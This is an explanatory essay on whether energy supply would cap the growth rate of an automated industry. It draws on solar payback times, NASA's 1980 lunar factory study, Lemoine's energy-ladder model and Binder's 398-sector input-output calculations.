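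Germany had to adjust to losing its gas only once, but a growing industry could face a shortage that keeps getting worse. Suppose an industry's factories could double every six months while its power supply could double only once a year. If the two start in balance and the factories expand at full speed, the power supply will meet half of the machines' needs after one year and a quarter after two. A cost share measured when supply was ample would be a poor guide to that economy.

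The industry would try to avoid an energy shortage by moving resources from factories into power plants. The cost-share argument assumes that this works, and it does if more labour, steel and machinery can produce power plants sooner. But if the power supply is already growing as fast as its own energy output allows, assigning more factories to it doesn't help.

### How growth changes the cost of power

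Energy's cost share also depends on how fast the economy is growing. This matters most for solar power, because nearly all its cost is in building the plant. It needs no fuel and costs little to run.

Suppose a solar plant costs $1 per watt and runs at a quarter of its peak output on average, so each watt yields 2.19 kWh a year. The yearly capital charge covers the owner's return on the money and the plant's wear. If each is 4% of the plant's cost, the charge is 8%, or 8 cents per watt. The electricity then costs about 4 cents per kWh.

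Now suppose the economy grows at 0.80 per year, doubling about every ten months. The resources used to build a solar plant could instead go into other equipment that would expand at that rate, so the plant has to earn 80% a year, plus 4% for wear. With a charge of 84%, the same plant's electricity costs about 38 cents per kWh.

The plant's design and materials have not changed. Its owner can wait decades for it to pay for itself when the economy is growing slowly, but tying up equipment for even a year is expensive when growth is fast.

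Energy's share of total cost need not rise tenfold, because the same higher charge applies to other equipment. For example, a product might cost $100 in the slow economy, with $5 going to solar electricity, $35 to other equipment (including suppliers' equipment) and $60 to human labour. The next table shows what happens if machines replace the workers and equipment prices stay the same.

| Cost of the product | 8% capital charge | 84% capital charge |
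| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar electricity | $5 | $52.50 |
| Other equipment | $35 | $367.50 |
| Human labour | $60 | $0 |
| Total | $100 | $420 |
| Energy's share | 5% | 12.5% |

The table leaves out the cost of the machines that replace the workers, and including it would bring energy's share below 12.5%. If equipment became more expensive, the costs of electricity and of other equipment would both rise in proportion, leaving the share unchanged.

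Once machines do all the work, almost every cost comes from equipment somewhere in the supply chain. If all equipment wears out at a similar rate, energy's share of cost equals the fraction of the industry's equipment that supplies energy. Raising the capital charge further doesn't change that fraction.

If the product is a machine that the industry needs in order to expand, the industry can't spend $420 to make $100 worth of equipment and still grow at 0.80 per year. To grow that fast, it would need plants that produce much more for each dollar invested in them. Energy's share of the cost would stay at 12.5% if solar plants and factories improved equally, but it would rise to more than half if only the factories improved, because electricity would still cost $52.50 for every $100 machine.

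Binder's calculations support the same conclusion for the technology that American industry uses now. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. In a simple model where all equipment is alike, that increase implies that roughly 23% of the equipment supplies energy. The conversion is rough, but 23% is many times energy's share in factory accounts today.

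Energy's share of manufacturing cost is small today because the economy grows slowly and pays a lot for human labour. Whether energy would limit an automated industry depends on how much of that industry's equipment would have to produce power, and today's electricity bill is a poor guide to that.

### Waiting for power at AI data centres

Electricity is a modest part of an AI data centre's cost because the computer chips are so expensive. Yet power has been hard to get during the rapid construction of these data centres in 2025 and 2026.

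Suppose a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $40 billion to build and equip, and that the equipment stays useful for five years on average. That works out to $8 billion a year. Running around the clock, the centre also uses about $530 million of electricity a year at 6 cents per kWh, or 6% of the two costs combined.

If the centre's power arrives a year late, the chips lose a year of their useful life, which costs the owner $8 billion. Paying ten times the normal price for a year of electricity would add only about $4.7 billion. The owner should therefore be willing to pay many times the normal price for power, as the cost-share argument implies.

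Developers have gone to great lengths to get power. The AI company xAI installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis instead of waiting for the grid to supply all its power. But developers' willingness to pay hasn't removed the delays. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company had chips it could not plug in because it didn't have enough finished buildings with power.

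A shortage like this is mainly a delay in getting power to the site. Natural gas and sunlight are plentiful, but a new data centre must also wait for generators, transformers, power lines and permission to connect. Free electricity would save our example data centre $530 million a year but would not help it open any sooner, whereas having the power line ready a year earlier could let it open a year earlier.

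If a sudden rise in demand surprised utilities and they then catch up, the power shortage works like a start-up delay. If every doubling of data centres needs new power plants and lines that take longer to build than the data centres themselves, the shortage limits the rate of growth. The electricity bill would look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Data centre owners can also shorten their wait by buying turbines already built or outbidding other customers for existing power. This lets a few companies grow faster than the electricity system around them.

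## Must an industry independent of the human economy grow at the pace of its own power supply?

A data centre owner who is short of power can outbid another customer for it, but a factory on the Moon, or an industry that has outgrown every grid on Earth, has to produce its own (energy closure). This is why some people see energy as the one limit that an independent industry cannot avoid.

### NASA's lunar factory

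*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes one of the earliest detailed designs for such an industry, a 100-tonne "seed" factory for the Moon that came out of a 1980 NASA summer study. Robots would pave a disc 120 metres across and set up machinery on it to dig lunar soil, separate it into chemical elements, make parts and assemble them. A roof of solar cells would cover the disc and supply all the electricity. The factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

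The team chose the one-year replication time as a reasonable starting point, then estimated how much machinery and power a factory would need to replicate that fast. Its central estimate for power was 1.7 megawatts, with a range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Most of the uncertainty came from the chemical plant, which might draw between 0.38 and 11 megawatts.

Running continuously at 1.7 megawatts, the factory uses about 15 million kWh a year. That is 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory, or seven times the energy needed to produce a kilogram of aluminium. The roof covers about 11,300 square metres, so it could supply this power by delivering 150 watts per square metre, which is 11% of the sunlight when the Sun is overhead. At the top of the power range, it would have to deliver 75%, which no solar cell can do. Cells that convert a fifth of the sunlight would then need a roof nearly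 four times as large as the factory.

Energy also limits how much of the time this factory can run. The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the solar cells generate nothing during the two-week lunar night. Running all night would take about 600,000 kWh of stored energy. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, typical of lithium-ion batteries, the batteries would weigh 3,000 tonnes, thirty times as much as the factory. Leaving the machines idle half the time is therefore better, even though the factory then takes twice as long to double.

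The growth table also shows that factories multiply faster if they build each copy together. If each factory builds its own copy, there are about 131,000 factories after 18 working years. If they all work on one new copy at a time, there are about 37 million, because each copy starts work sooner. This raises the growth rate from 0.69 to about 1 per working year. Connecting each solar panel as soon as it is ready shortens the energy floor for the same reason.

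### Why energy is hard to import

Besides energy closure, Freitas and Gilbreath list matter closure, which extends parts closure to raw materials, and information closure, which means the factory can control the whole process without outside help. A factory can have all of these and still take in sunlight and soil from its surroundings.

Earlier studies of space manufacturing concluded that a factory could make 90% to 96% of its own mass. It would import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings, which are hard to make but light. A 100-tonne copy of the factory would need 4 to 10 tonnes of these parts.

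Fuel is much heavier. Supplying 15 million kWh with diesel would take over 1,200 tonnes, even if a generator could turn all of the fuel's energy into electricity. The Moon has no air to burn it in, so the shipment would also have to include about 4,000 tonnes of oxygen. A remote factory can therefore import some of its parts much more easily than some of its energy, which is the best physical reason for treating energy as special.

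Nuclear fuel is an exception. A conventional reactor could generate 15 million kWh from roughly 40 kg of uranium fuel, which weighs far less than the vitamin parts. But the factory would then have to build reactors or import them from Earth.

### Solar factories that run on their own panels

The Earth-based version of this idea was the "solar breeder", a factory that makes solar panels using power from panels it has already made. The name echoes the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The American panel maker Solarex devoted a chapter to the solar breeder in a report for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977).

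In the 1980s, Solarex had 200 kilowatts of panels on the roofs of its production buildings in Frederick, Maryland, according to Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring*. If panels had an energy payback time of four years, a roof like that would supply enough energy to make 50 kilowatts of new panels a year. A factory that kept them all would grow at 0.25 per year and double its power supply in 2.8 years. If it sold half of them, doubling would take 5.5 years.

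Solar panels on a factory's roof don't give it energy closure, however, because making the materials it buys also takes energy. A present-day panel in Europe takes a little over three months to recover the electricity used to make its silicon and assemble it, so a breeder that supplied only this electricity might appear able to double every ten weeks. If the breeder had to supply all the energy counted in the panel's one-year payback time, it could double no faster than about every eight months.

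The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a much more ambitious breeder in 1995, which Freitas and Merkle describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Small robots called auxons would run on electrified ceramic tracks across a desert. Some would scrape up soil and carry it to electric furnaces, and others would turn the resulting metals and silicon into more robots, tracks and solar panels. The population would double every three to six months. Once the colony was large enough, people could use its power to desalinate seawater or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

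Lackner and Wendt limited their colony to common elements because using rare ones would mean processing much more soil, which would take more energy and slow the colony's growth. They also avoided cryolite, the fluorine mineral that lets aluminium makers work at lower temperatures, so their furnaces would have to reach about 2,300 °C. Bass explains in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article based on interviews with the two physicists, that such heat is too expensive for today's industry but would be practical for a colony with plenty of solar power.

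That is true of a finished colony, but a growing one can use only the sunlight that lands on the panels it has already built, however much falls on the desert. Any power it uses for hotter furnaces is unavailable for making more panels.

Suppose the colony's panels deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. To double every six months, the colony must use no more than about 250 kWh to build each new square metre of panel and everything that goes with it, including its share of the tracks, furnaces and robots. With present-day panels that have an energy payback time of one year in Europe, the panel alone takes the equivalent of about 200 kWh per square metre. Doubling every three months would lower the limit to about 125 kWh. A six-month doubling time is therefore just about conceivable with today's panels, if the rest of the colony takes very little energy to build, but a three-month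 one would require better panels.

The article's growth figures aren't quite consistent. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. In that time it would double twenty times, reaching about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, or 16 years.

### How much power is left over

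The calculation behind the energy floor also shows how much power a growing solar fleet has to spare. A fleet that grows at a rate g and has a payback time of A years spends a fraction gA of its output on building new panels. The fraction left for everything else is therefore

1 − gA

If the energy payback time is one year and the fleet of panels grows at 0.40 per year, building new panels takes 40% of the fleet's output and leaves 60% for other uses. At 1.20 per year, building them would take 120%, so the fleet would need outside energy equal to a fifth of what it generates.

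| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Left over, 4-year payback | Left over, 1-year payback | Left over, 10-day payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 6.9 years | 60% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| 0.40 | 21 months | −60% | 60% | 99% |
| 1.00 | 8.3 months | −300% | 0% | 97% |
| 1.20 | 6.9 months | −380% | −20% | 97% |

Some of the remaining power must also go to building the machines that will use the new electricity. If making those machines takes as much energy as they use in half a year, a fleet growing at 0.40 per year uses another 20% of its output to build them. That leaves 40% for replacement and for people.

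The real solar industry has grown fast enough to run an energy deficit. In 2010, world solar capacity rose from roughly 23 to 40 gigawatts, a growth rate of 0.55 per year. At that pace, any fleet with an energy payback time longer than 1.8 years uses more energy than it produces. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University estimated in 2013 that the industry was still a net consumer of electricity in 2010 but had probably become a net producer by 2012. They expected that before 2020 it would make up for the electricity it had used in its early growth.

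The energy balance is now much better because payback times are shorter and growth is slower. Capacity rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 terawatts in 2024, a growth rate of about 0.32 per year. Building the new panels took the equivalent of 32% of the fleet's output if the payback time was one year, or about half if it was the 1.6 years that Binder estimates for an electrified economy. At either payback time, the industry could have grown faster without running an energy deficit.

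The earlier deficit didn't stop solar power from growing, because other power plants supplied the missing energy.

### When solar power can sustain growth

The formula above treats the energy needed to build a panel as fixed, but manufacturers can choose how much energy, labour and machinery to use. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025), the economist Derek Lemoine accounts for this choice. He adds energy to a standard model of economic growth and asks which energy sources could keep output per person rising indefinitely.

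The answer depends on the energy source. Wood and crops need land, so a growing population has less of them per person. Coal needs workers and machines for every tonne, but new mines can keep pace with the population. In the model, coal can therefore keep output per person steady, but raising it requires better technology. Solar panels are made in factories and then deliver energy for years with little further work, so they are the only source in the model that can drive growth by itself.

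If making solar panels requires labour that energy cannot replace, the number of workers limits the number of panels. Lemoine finds two ways around this limit.

Manufacturers might be able to substitute energy for labour and machinery. If the elasticity of substitution were greater than one, panel makers would use more and more energy in place of everything else as it became abundant, until solar energy was the main input to making solar panels. Each panel would also have to generate enough energy to make this worthwhile. The German gas shortage implied an elasticity of only about 0.14. That figure describes a single year, and substitution gets easier over time, but it is hard to see how more electricity could replace most of the equipment in a silicon plant.

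In the case more relevant to an automated industry, robots make the panels, and robots and energy make more robots. Growth can then continue even with an elasticity of exactly one, again provided that panels produce enough energy. The stocks of robots and panels grow together, so neither runs short. Lemoine points out that most economic models of robots building robots ignore the energy the robots need to run. Scarce energy would tend to halt that growth.

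A simplified example shows how energy and robots jointly set the pace. Suppose an industry has R robots and E units of solar power, and divides both between making panels and making robots. Using everything to make panels would add a√(RE) units of power a year, while using everything to make robots would add b√(RE) robots. If the industry chooses the best mix of robots and panels and nothing wears out, both stocks grow at a rate of

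g = ½√(ab)

If panels become twice as easy to make, a doubles and the industry grows 41% faster. Making robots twice as easy to build speeds up growth by the same amount. Energy therefore limits growth no more than robots do, although the industry cannot grow without it.

### The energy cliff

Lemoine relates these outcomes to energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy a source produces for each unit of energy spent obtaining it. At an EROI of 20, a society spends 5% of its energy on getting more energy. The share is 10% at an EROI of 10, 20% at 5 and 50% at 2. Energy analysts call this the net energy cliff, because a fall from 20 to 10 makes little difference, while a fall from 2 to 1 leaves no energy for anything else.

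Lemoine cites estimates of the minimum EROI needed to sustain society that include 5, about 10 and 11, and one study that gives a range from 1.1 to 15. Two analyses put the EROI of a renewable energy system at around 5, which would be a concern if the higher minimums are right. In Lemoine's own model, the EROI needed to avoid decline is slightly above 1, or exactly 1 if the population is constant. If the EROI is far above that threshold, solar power made by robots leads to what he calls a "net energy ramp", where each panel produces enough energy both to add more panels and to supply the rest of the economy.

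He also warns against reading too much into a single EROI figure, because it depends on choices as well as technology. If panels improve and their makers respond by using more energy and less labour, EROI can fall even as the economy gets richer. In his simulations, EROI can be above the threshold in an economy that is running short of energy.

EROI is also a poor guide to how fast an industry can grow. A society needs a high EROI to maintain its energy supply, but doubling quickly requires a short energy payback time. A conventional panel that lasts 30 years and pays back its energy in one year has an EROI of 30. The plastic-film system in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* lasts one year and pays back its energy in about ten days, so its EROI is about 35. Although these EROIs are similar, the conventional panels could double on their own output in about eight months and the film system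 in about seven days.

In Lemoine's "energy ladder" model, a society that burned only wood might never have produced enough to pay for developing solar panels. Coal can make it rich enough to develop oil, and oil can make it rich enough to develop solar. An automated industry would start much further up that ladder, with power from existing grids.

### Growing on borrowed power

Suppose an automated industry draws one gigawatt from the grid and can eventually get a tenth of the world's electricity. The world generates an average of about 3,500 gigawatts, so the industry could use up to 350. It could therefore double eight times, to 256 gigawatts, before its own power supply had to grow with it.

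How much this helps depends on how fast the industry's factories could grow with plenty of power. Suppose they could double every six months. If the industry had to build its own solar power, and the panels took a year to generate the energy used to make them and another five months to generate the energy needed for the machines, it could double only once a year.

The industry can keep its 350 gigawatts after it reaches the limit, but growth still slows to one doubling a year because the outside supply is then fixed and further growth has to come from new panels. If T is the industry's total power, including what it gets from the grid, it can add T/(A + B) each year, which is the same growth rate as if it had owned all of its power from the beginning.

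| Years | Own power only | Grid power up to 350 GW, then its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| 2 | 4 GW | 16 GW |
| 4 | 16 GW | 256 GW |
| 6 | 64 GW | about 1,200 GW |
| 8 | 256 GW | about 4,800 GW |
| 10 | 1,024 GW | about 19,000 GW |

Access to the grid puts the industry a little over four years ahead, and the lead then stays the same, so grid power postpones the energy limit but doesn't remove it. By the tenth year, the industry uses more than five times as much power as the world now generates, and less than 2% of that comes from the grid.

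Four years could still matter a great deal. How large an automated industry could get in its first few years would depend much more on how quickly utilities could connect it than on its energy payback time. The eighth doubling alone would add 128 gigawatts in six months, and the delays at data centres suggest this would be very difficult.

An industry can borrow energy in other ways too. If it buys solar panels, it benefits from the energy used to make them without having to supply that energy itself. It can also burn coal or gas, which it could even extract itself.

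A site with no grid or fuel offers none of these advantages. NASA's lunar factory would start with only what arrives in its 100-tonne seed, including 22 tonnes of solar roof. To grow from 1.7 megawatts to 350 gigawatts, it would have to double more than 17 times using only power from its own panels. At two calendar years per doubling, this would take about 35 years.

### How far the payback time could fall

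The commenter who gave the example of the self-copying solar factory thought even a year was optimistic, citing payback times of one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil. These figures leave out energy storage, which aluminium smelters and chip plants would need because they cannot tolerate long shutdowns. After including storage and the factory itself, the commenter estimated that a factory running on sun or wind would take years to copy itself.

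The upper end of the solar range is out of date, since recent assessments put the payback time at around one year. The wind figure would allow a power supply to double in a little over four months if nothing else took energy to build.

How much storage matters depends on how long the batteries must supply power. Enough lithium-ion storage for one night adds little to a payback time of a year, but making enough for five cloudy days would take about 190 days of a solar system's output, which would raise the payback time by half. Iron-air batteries could store as much and take only about 19 days of output to make, if they work as Binder expects. Storage is therefore a serious problem for an industry that relies on today's batteries in a cloudy place, but a small one in a desert.

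One reply predicted that fusion would outperform solar power, but no fusion power plant exists whose payback time we could measure. The reply that cited duckweed, a small floating plant, accepted the commenter's analysis for current solar technology but not for the best technology that might be possible.

The commenter mostly agreed, and suggested that the payback time would fall until the panels became too fragile. Solar cells cannot become much more efficient, so most of the improvement would have to come from using less energy to make each panel. Panels made with less and less material would eventually be too weak to survive a windstorm.

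Higher efficiency alone could not cut a solar panel's energy payback time from a year to weeks. Today's panels convert about 23% of sunlight into electricity, and an ordinary cell with a single light-absorbing layer cannot exceed about 33%. If making a panel took the same energy as now, reaching that limit would cut a one-year payback time only to about eight months. Even a cell with an unlimited number of layers could convert only about 68% of ordinary sunlight, which would cut the payback time to about four months.

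Duckweed grows fast without being efficient. Suppose a mat of it captures 3% of the sunlight at a sunny site, or about half a megajoule per square metre per day. If the mat contains 30 grams of dry plant matter per square metre, that matter also holds about half a megajoule. The mat can double in about a day because it contains so little material. A solar panel weighing 11.6 kg per square metre has nearly 400 times as much, and much of it took a lot of energy to make.

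Duckweed lives on sheltered ponds and doesn't have to build smelters, so we can't infer from it how light a useful power system could be. Binder tries to answer that question with an engineering design for a film, using steel staples and a one-year lifetime to deal with its fragility. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that a payback time of around a year limits a factory that uses today's panels, but it remained uncertain how thin a panel could get and still work outdoors.

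### When energy closure doesn't slow growth

In the NASA team's method for checking a design, energy is one of eleven things the factory has to provide for itself. The others include machines, parts, minerals, transport and repairs. For each, the designers ask whether the factory can provide it at all, provide enough for a complete copy, and do so fast enough. If the power plant is too slow, they can redesign it or allow more time for replication, as they would if the assembly robots were too slow.

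*Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, also calls for nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information. An independent industry has to meet its own energy needs, but something else might be even harder to supply quickly enough.

The independent industry in the earlier example has an energy floor of 12.5 months. If its factories could double in six months, doing so would take twice as much power as the industry has, so energy would limit it to doubling every 12.5 months. If the factories took two years to double, growth would use only about half of the power, and adding more panels would not speed it up. The industry has complete energy closure in both cases, but energy limits its growth only if the factories could otherwise double in less than 12.5 months.

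Even an industry with power to spare has to build its power equipment, which takes factory time. Suppose this equipment takes up a quarter of the factories' work. If engineers halved the work needed to make it, the factories could build a complete copy of the industry with 12.5% less work. The industry would grow about 14% faster, even though no machine was ever idle for lack of electricity.

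## What limits growth when every sector is counted at once?

A growing industry has to expand its mines, power plants, steelworks and factories together, because each of them uses what the others make. Input-output tables are official statistics on what each sector of an economy buys from every other. Combined with data on the equipment each sector owns, they can be used to calculate how fast all the sectors could grow together.

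The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners later used the method to study how fast industry could rearm. The Census Bureau now surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns their answers into tables. The latest detailed set covers 2017.

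### An economy with two sectors

Suppose an economy makes only electricity and machines. Its power plants consist of machines, and so do the factories that make machines. Three numbers describe its production methods:

- A power plant that generates one gigawatt-hour (GWh) a year contains 20 tonnes of machinery.
- Making a tonne of machinery uses 0.02 GWh of electricity.
- A factory that makes one tonne of machinery a year contains 0.6 tonnes of machinery.

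If the factories make 1,000 tonnes of machinery a year, they need 20 GWh of electricity, and the economy looks like this:

| | Power plants | Machine factories | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly output | 20 GWh | 1,000 tonnes | |
| Electricity used per year | 0 | 20 GWh | 20 GWh |
| Machinery in place | 400 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

The economy has 1,000 tonnes of machinery and makes another 1,000 tonnes a year. If it reinvests everything, it grows at 1.0 per year and doubles in 8.3 months.

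The same answer holds at any size. If the factories make M tonnes a year, the power plants must contain 20 × 0.02 × M = 0.4M tonnes of machinery and the factories 0.6M tonnes. To grow at a rate g, the economy has to add g times this machinery each year, and it has M tonnes of new machinery to do it with:

g × (0.4M + 0.6M) = M, and therefore g = 1/(0.4 + 0.6) = 1.0

This is the maximum growth rate, the fastest the production methods allow when every sector grows at the same rate and all output goes back into growth. Any other split of machinery between sectors leaves some of it idle. With 300 tonnes of machinery in power plants and 700 in factories, for example, there is only enough electricity to make 750 tonnes a year.

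The 0.4 is the number of years a new power plant takes to generate the electricity used to build it, and the 0.6 is the number of years a new factory takes to make as much machinery as it contains. If factories had unlimited free electricity, they could grow at 1/0.6, or 1.67 per year. If the economy had factories to spare, its power plants could grow at 1/0.4, or 2.5 per year. The whole economy grows at only 1/(0.4 + 0.6), or 1.0 per year, because it has to produce both the electricity and the machinery, so the two times add.

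Both sectors limit the growth rate. Halving the machinery needed in power plants would raise it to 1.25, and halving the machinery needed in factories would raise it to 1.43.

Wear lowers the rate a little. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, replacing it takes 100 of the 1,000 tonnes, and growth falls to 0.9 per year.

### From two sectors to 398

The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for 398 sectors of the American economy. When people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, each sector's output has three uses. Other sectors use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment:

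x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every sector's yearly output. A holds the production recipes, such as how many dollars' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. B holds the equipment and buildings each sector needs per dollar of yearly output (its capital intensity), broken down by what they are made of. D holds the part of B that wears out each year. The task is to find the mix of sectors that allows the largest growth rate g. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, which is about tables of positive numbers, guarantees exactly one such mix.

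The equipment data are less detailed than the recipes. The government reports equipment for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives every sector the average capital intensity of its group. He also adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which private firms depend on but don't own. These raise the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The calculation replaces the workers with two more sectors, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it does the physical work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of about 130 people. The inputs for making robots are a blend of those used by four existing sectors: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

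The results depend on how many hours the equipment runs:

| How factories run | Labour free | Robots and computing at central cost | Ten times that cost | Doubling time at central cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 15 months |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 10.5 months |
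| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 6.6 months |

An automated economy would probably fall between the last two rows. Robots can service machines faster than people can, but cutting tools still wear out and equipment still has to cool.

At the central cost estimate, robots and computing hardly limit growth, because they replace workers so cheaply. A $30,000 robot that does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy can't double that fast, because almost everything it has to build is something other than robots, which make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix.

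By Binder's own figures, with factories running around the clock, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to eighteen, although he has since written that such an increase would not change the growth rate significantly. The true cost could be even higher, since estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. However, software built for one task often needs much less computing than a brain would.

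In the fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery would make up 37% of output, compared with about 6% in America today. Machinery's share alone would be 16 times as large as it is now, and the share of primary metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, because prices would change a great deal along the way.

Calculated growth rates for other rich countries are similar. For 18 of them, Binder used a coarser table with 45 sectors and assumed free labour. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 in this version, about a tenth lower than in the detailed one. American production methods therefore don't seem unusually favourable to growth.

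Energy makes a larger difference than nationality. All the figures so far assume the present mix of fossil fuels. Binder also replaced the whole energy supply with one technology at a time, with factories running around the clock and equipment at the prices expected in 2030:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present mix | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Solar, no storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
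| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

At 2023 prices, solar power with batteries allows growth of only 0.37 per year, or a doubling every 22 months. Most of the slowdown comes from the batteries. A night's worth of lithium-ion storage adds only about 5% to the energy payback time of present-day panels, but batteries are expensive, and in an input-output table an expensive product is one that ties up a lot of factories and materials. This estimate includes only four hours of storage, well short of a night, so an independent industry would have to buy more batteries or stop working after dark.

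### Better recipes

American manufacturers chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. They built durable, labour-saving machines in plants where people could work. An automated economy would use different methods, and Binder estimates that it could double every four to eight months (a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year) without any new technology.

The safest change is to leave out things that only people need. Offices are the largest saving, but a mine without workers also doesn't need a canteen, a payroll department or cabs on its trucks.

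Three other changes are harder to estimate. The best tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and good AI management might close a third of that gap. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for nearly all its life, so there is little point in paying for the later decades. And since robots and computing would cost about 8% of a present-day wage, factories could use more of this labour and less machinery.

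Old production methods offer another way to grow faster. In 1947, a steel mill had many more workers than a modern mill but less equipment per tonne of steel, and equipment determines the growth rate once labour is nearly free. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because most of the progress went into replacing workers with machines.

To see how much old methods could help, he treats the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as separate islands. Each island uses only its own methods, but the islands can trade 97 kinds of goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. The calculation finds the cheapest source for each good, and heavy industrial products mostly come from the oldest islands.

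| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 methods, nothing for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, nothing for human workers | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Old methods for all 97 goods, with better management and cheaper equipment too | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

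These figures allow for construction delays, though they assume that robots build much faster than people do now.

The third row is probably the most trustworthy of the faster estimates, because it compares tonnes with tonnes and kilowatt-hours with kilowatt-hours, and its only other change is to leave out what people need. The last row depends on much weaker evidence. For machinery, it compares inflation-adjusted sales in 1987 and 2017, and the adjustment may not capture how much better the newer products are. The limits on how cheap equipment could become are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

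### Which sector sets the pace?

Binder also calculated payback times for individual sectors. A sector's payback time is how long it must run to produce everything its own expansion requires from it, including what it sells to suppliers. For steel, this includes the steel in new steelworks, in the machine tools that make parts for them, and in the trucks that deliver those parts. One divided by the payback time is the growth rate the economy could reach if only that sector's output were scarce.

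In this calculation, factories run around the clock, nothing exists to serve human workers, and construction takes no time. In the solar version, all energy is electricity from present-day solar panels.

| Sector | Payback time in years, present energy | Payback time in years, solar | Growth it would allow, present energy | Growth it would allow, solar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 | 9 | 89 |
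| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 | 12 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 | 13 | 13 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 | 19 | 19 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 | 20 | 19 |
| Material handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 | 22 | 22 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 | 36 | 36 |
| Whole economy | | | 1.15 | 0.48 |

No single sector comes close to accounting for the limit on growth. With the present energy supply, oil and gas has the longest payback time, at 0.111 years, or about six weeks. That alone would allow growth of 9 per year, but the economy as a whole can reach only 1.15 per year.

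An economy that grows at a rate of 1.15 per year takes 0.87 years to produce as much equipment as it has. If payback times add up in the real economy as they do in the two-sector example, the seven sectors in the table account for 0.45 of those 0.87 years, and nearly 400 other sectors account for the rest. This sum is only approximate, because payback times add up exactly only when there is just one kind of machine, and the real economy uses many.

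We can check the approximation against Binder's free-energy test. Oil and gas have a payback time of 0.111 years, and electric power has one of 0.082 years. Subtracting both from 0.87 years leaves 0.68 years, which implies a growth rate of 1.48 per year. Binder's full calculation gives about 1.5 when all energy is free, so the approximation works well here.

By the same rule, free oil and gas would speed up growth by about 15% and free machine tools by about 10%. This economy has no single bottleneck. It grows slowly compared with any one sector's limit because it has to make many different things, and improving one of them helps only in proportion to its share of the total.

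Energy is still the largest part, and much larger than its share of manufacturing cost would suggest.

In the solar economy, a present-day solar power system takes 1.57 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, which alone limits growth to 0.64 per year. The economy actually grows at 0.48 per year, so unlimited supplies of every other good would raise growth by at most a third. With unlimited energy, the solar economy would need much the same factories as the fossil one, so it should also be able to grow at about 1.5 per year, three times its current rate. Energy is therefore the main limit on a solar economy with today's technology, and one sizeable limit among many on a fossil economy.

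The same numbers give a rough estimate of how better panels would affect growth. If energy is left out, the economy takes about 0.67 years to reproduce its equipment, and today's solar power adds about 1.4 years. Halving the added time would raise growth from 0.48 to about 0.73 per year. Replacing today's solar power with Binder's film system, which takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, would raise growth to about 1.4 per year and cut the doubling time to six months. After that, even free power would barely speed up growth, and doubling in weeks would require faster ways of making almost everything else.

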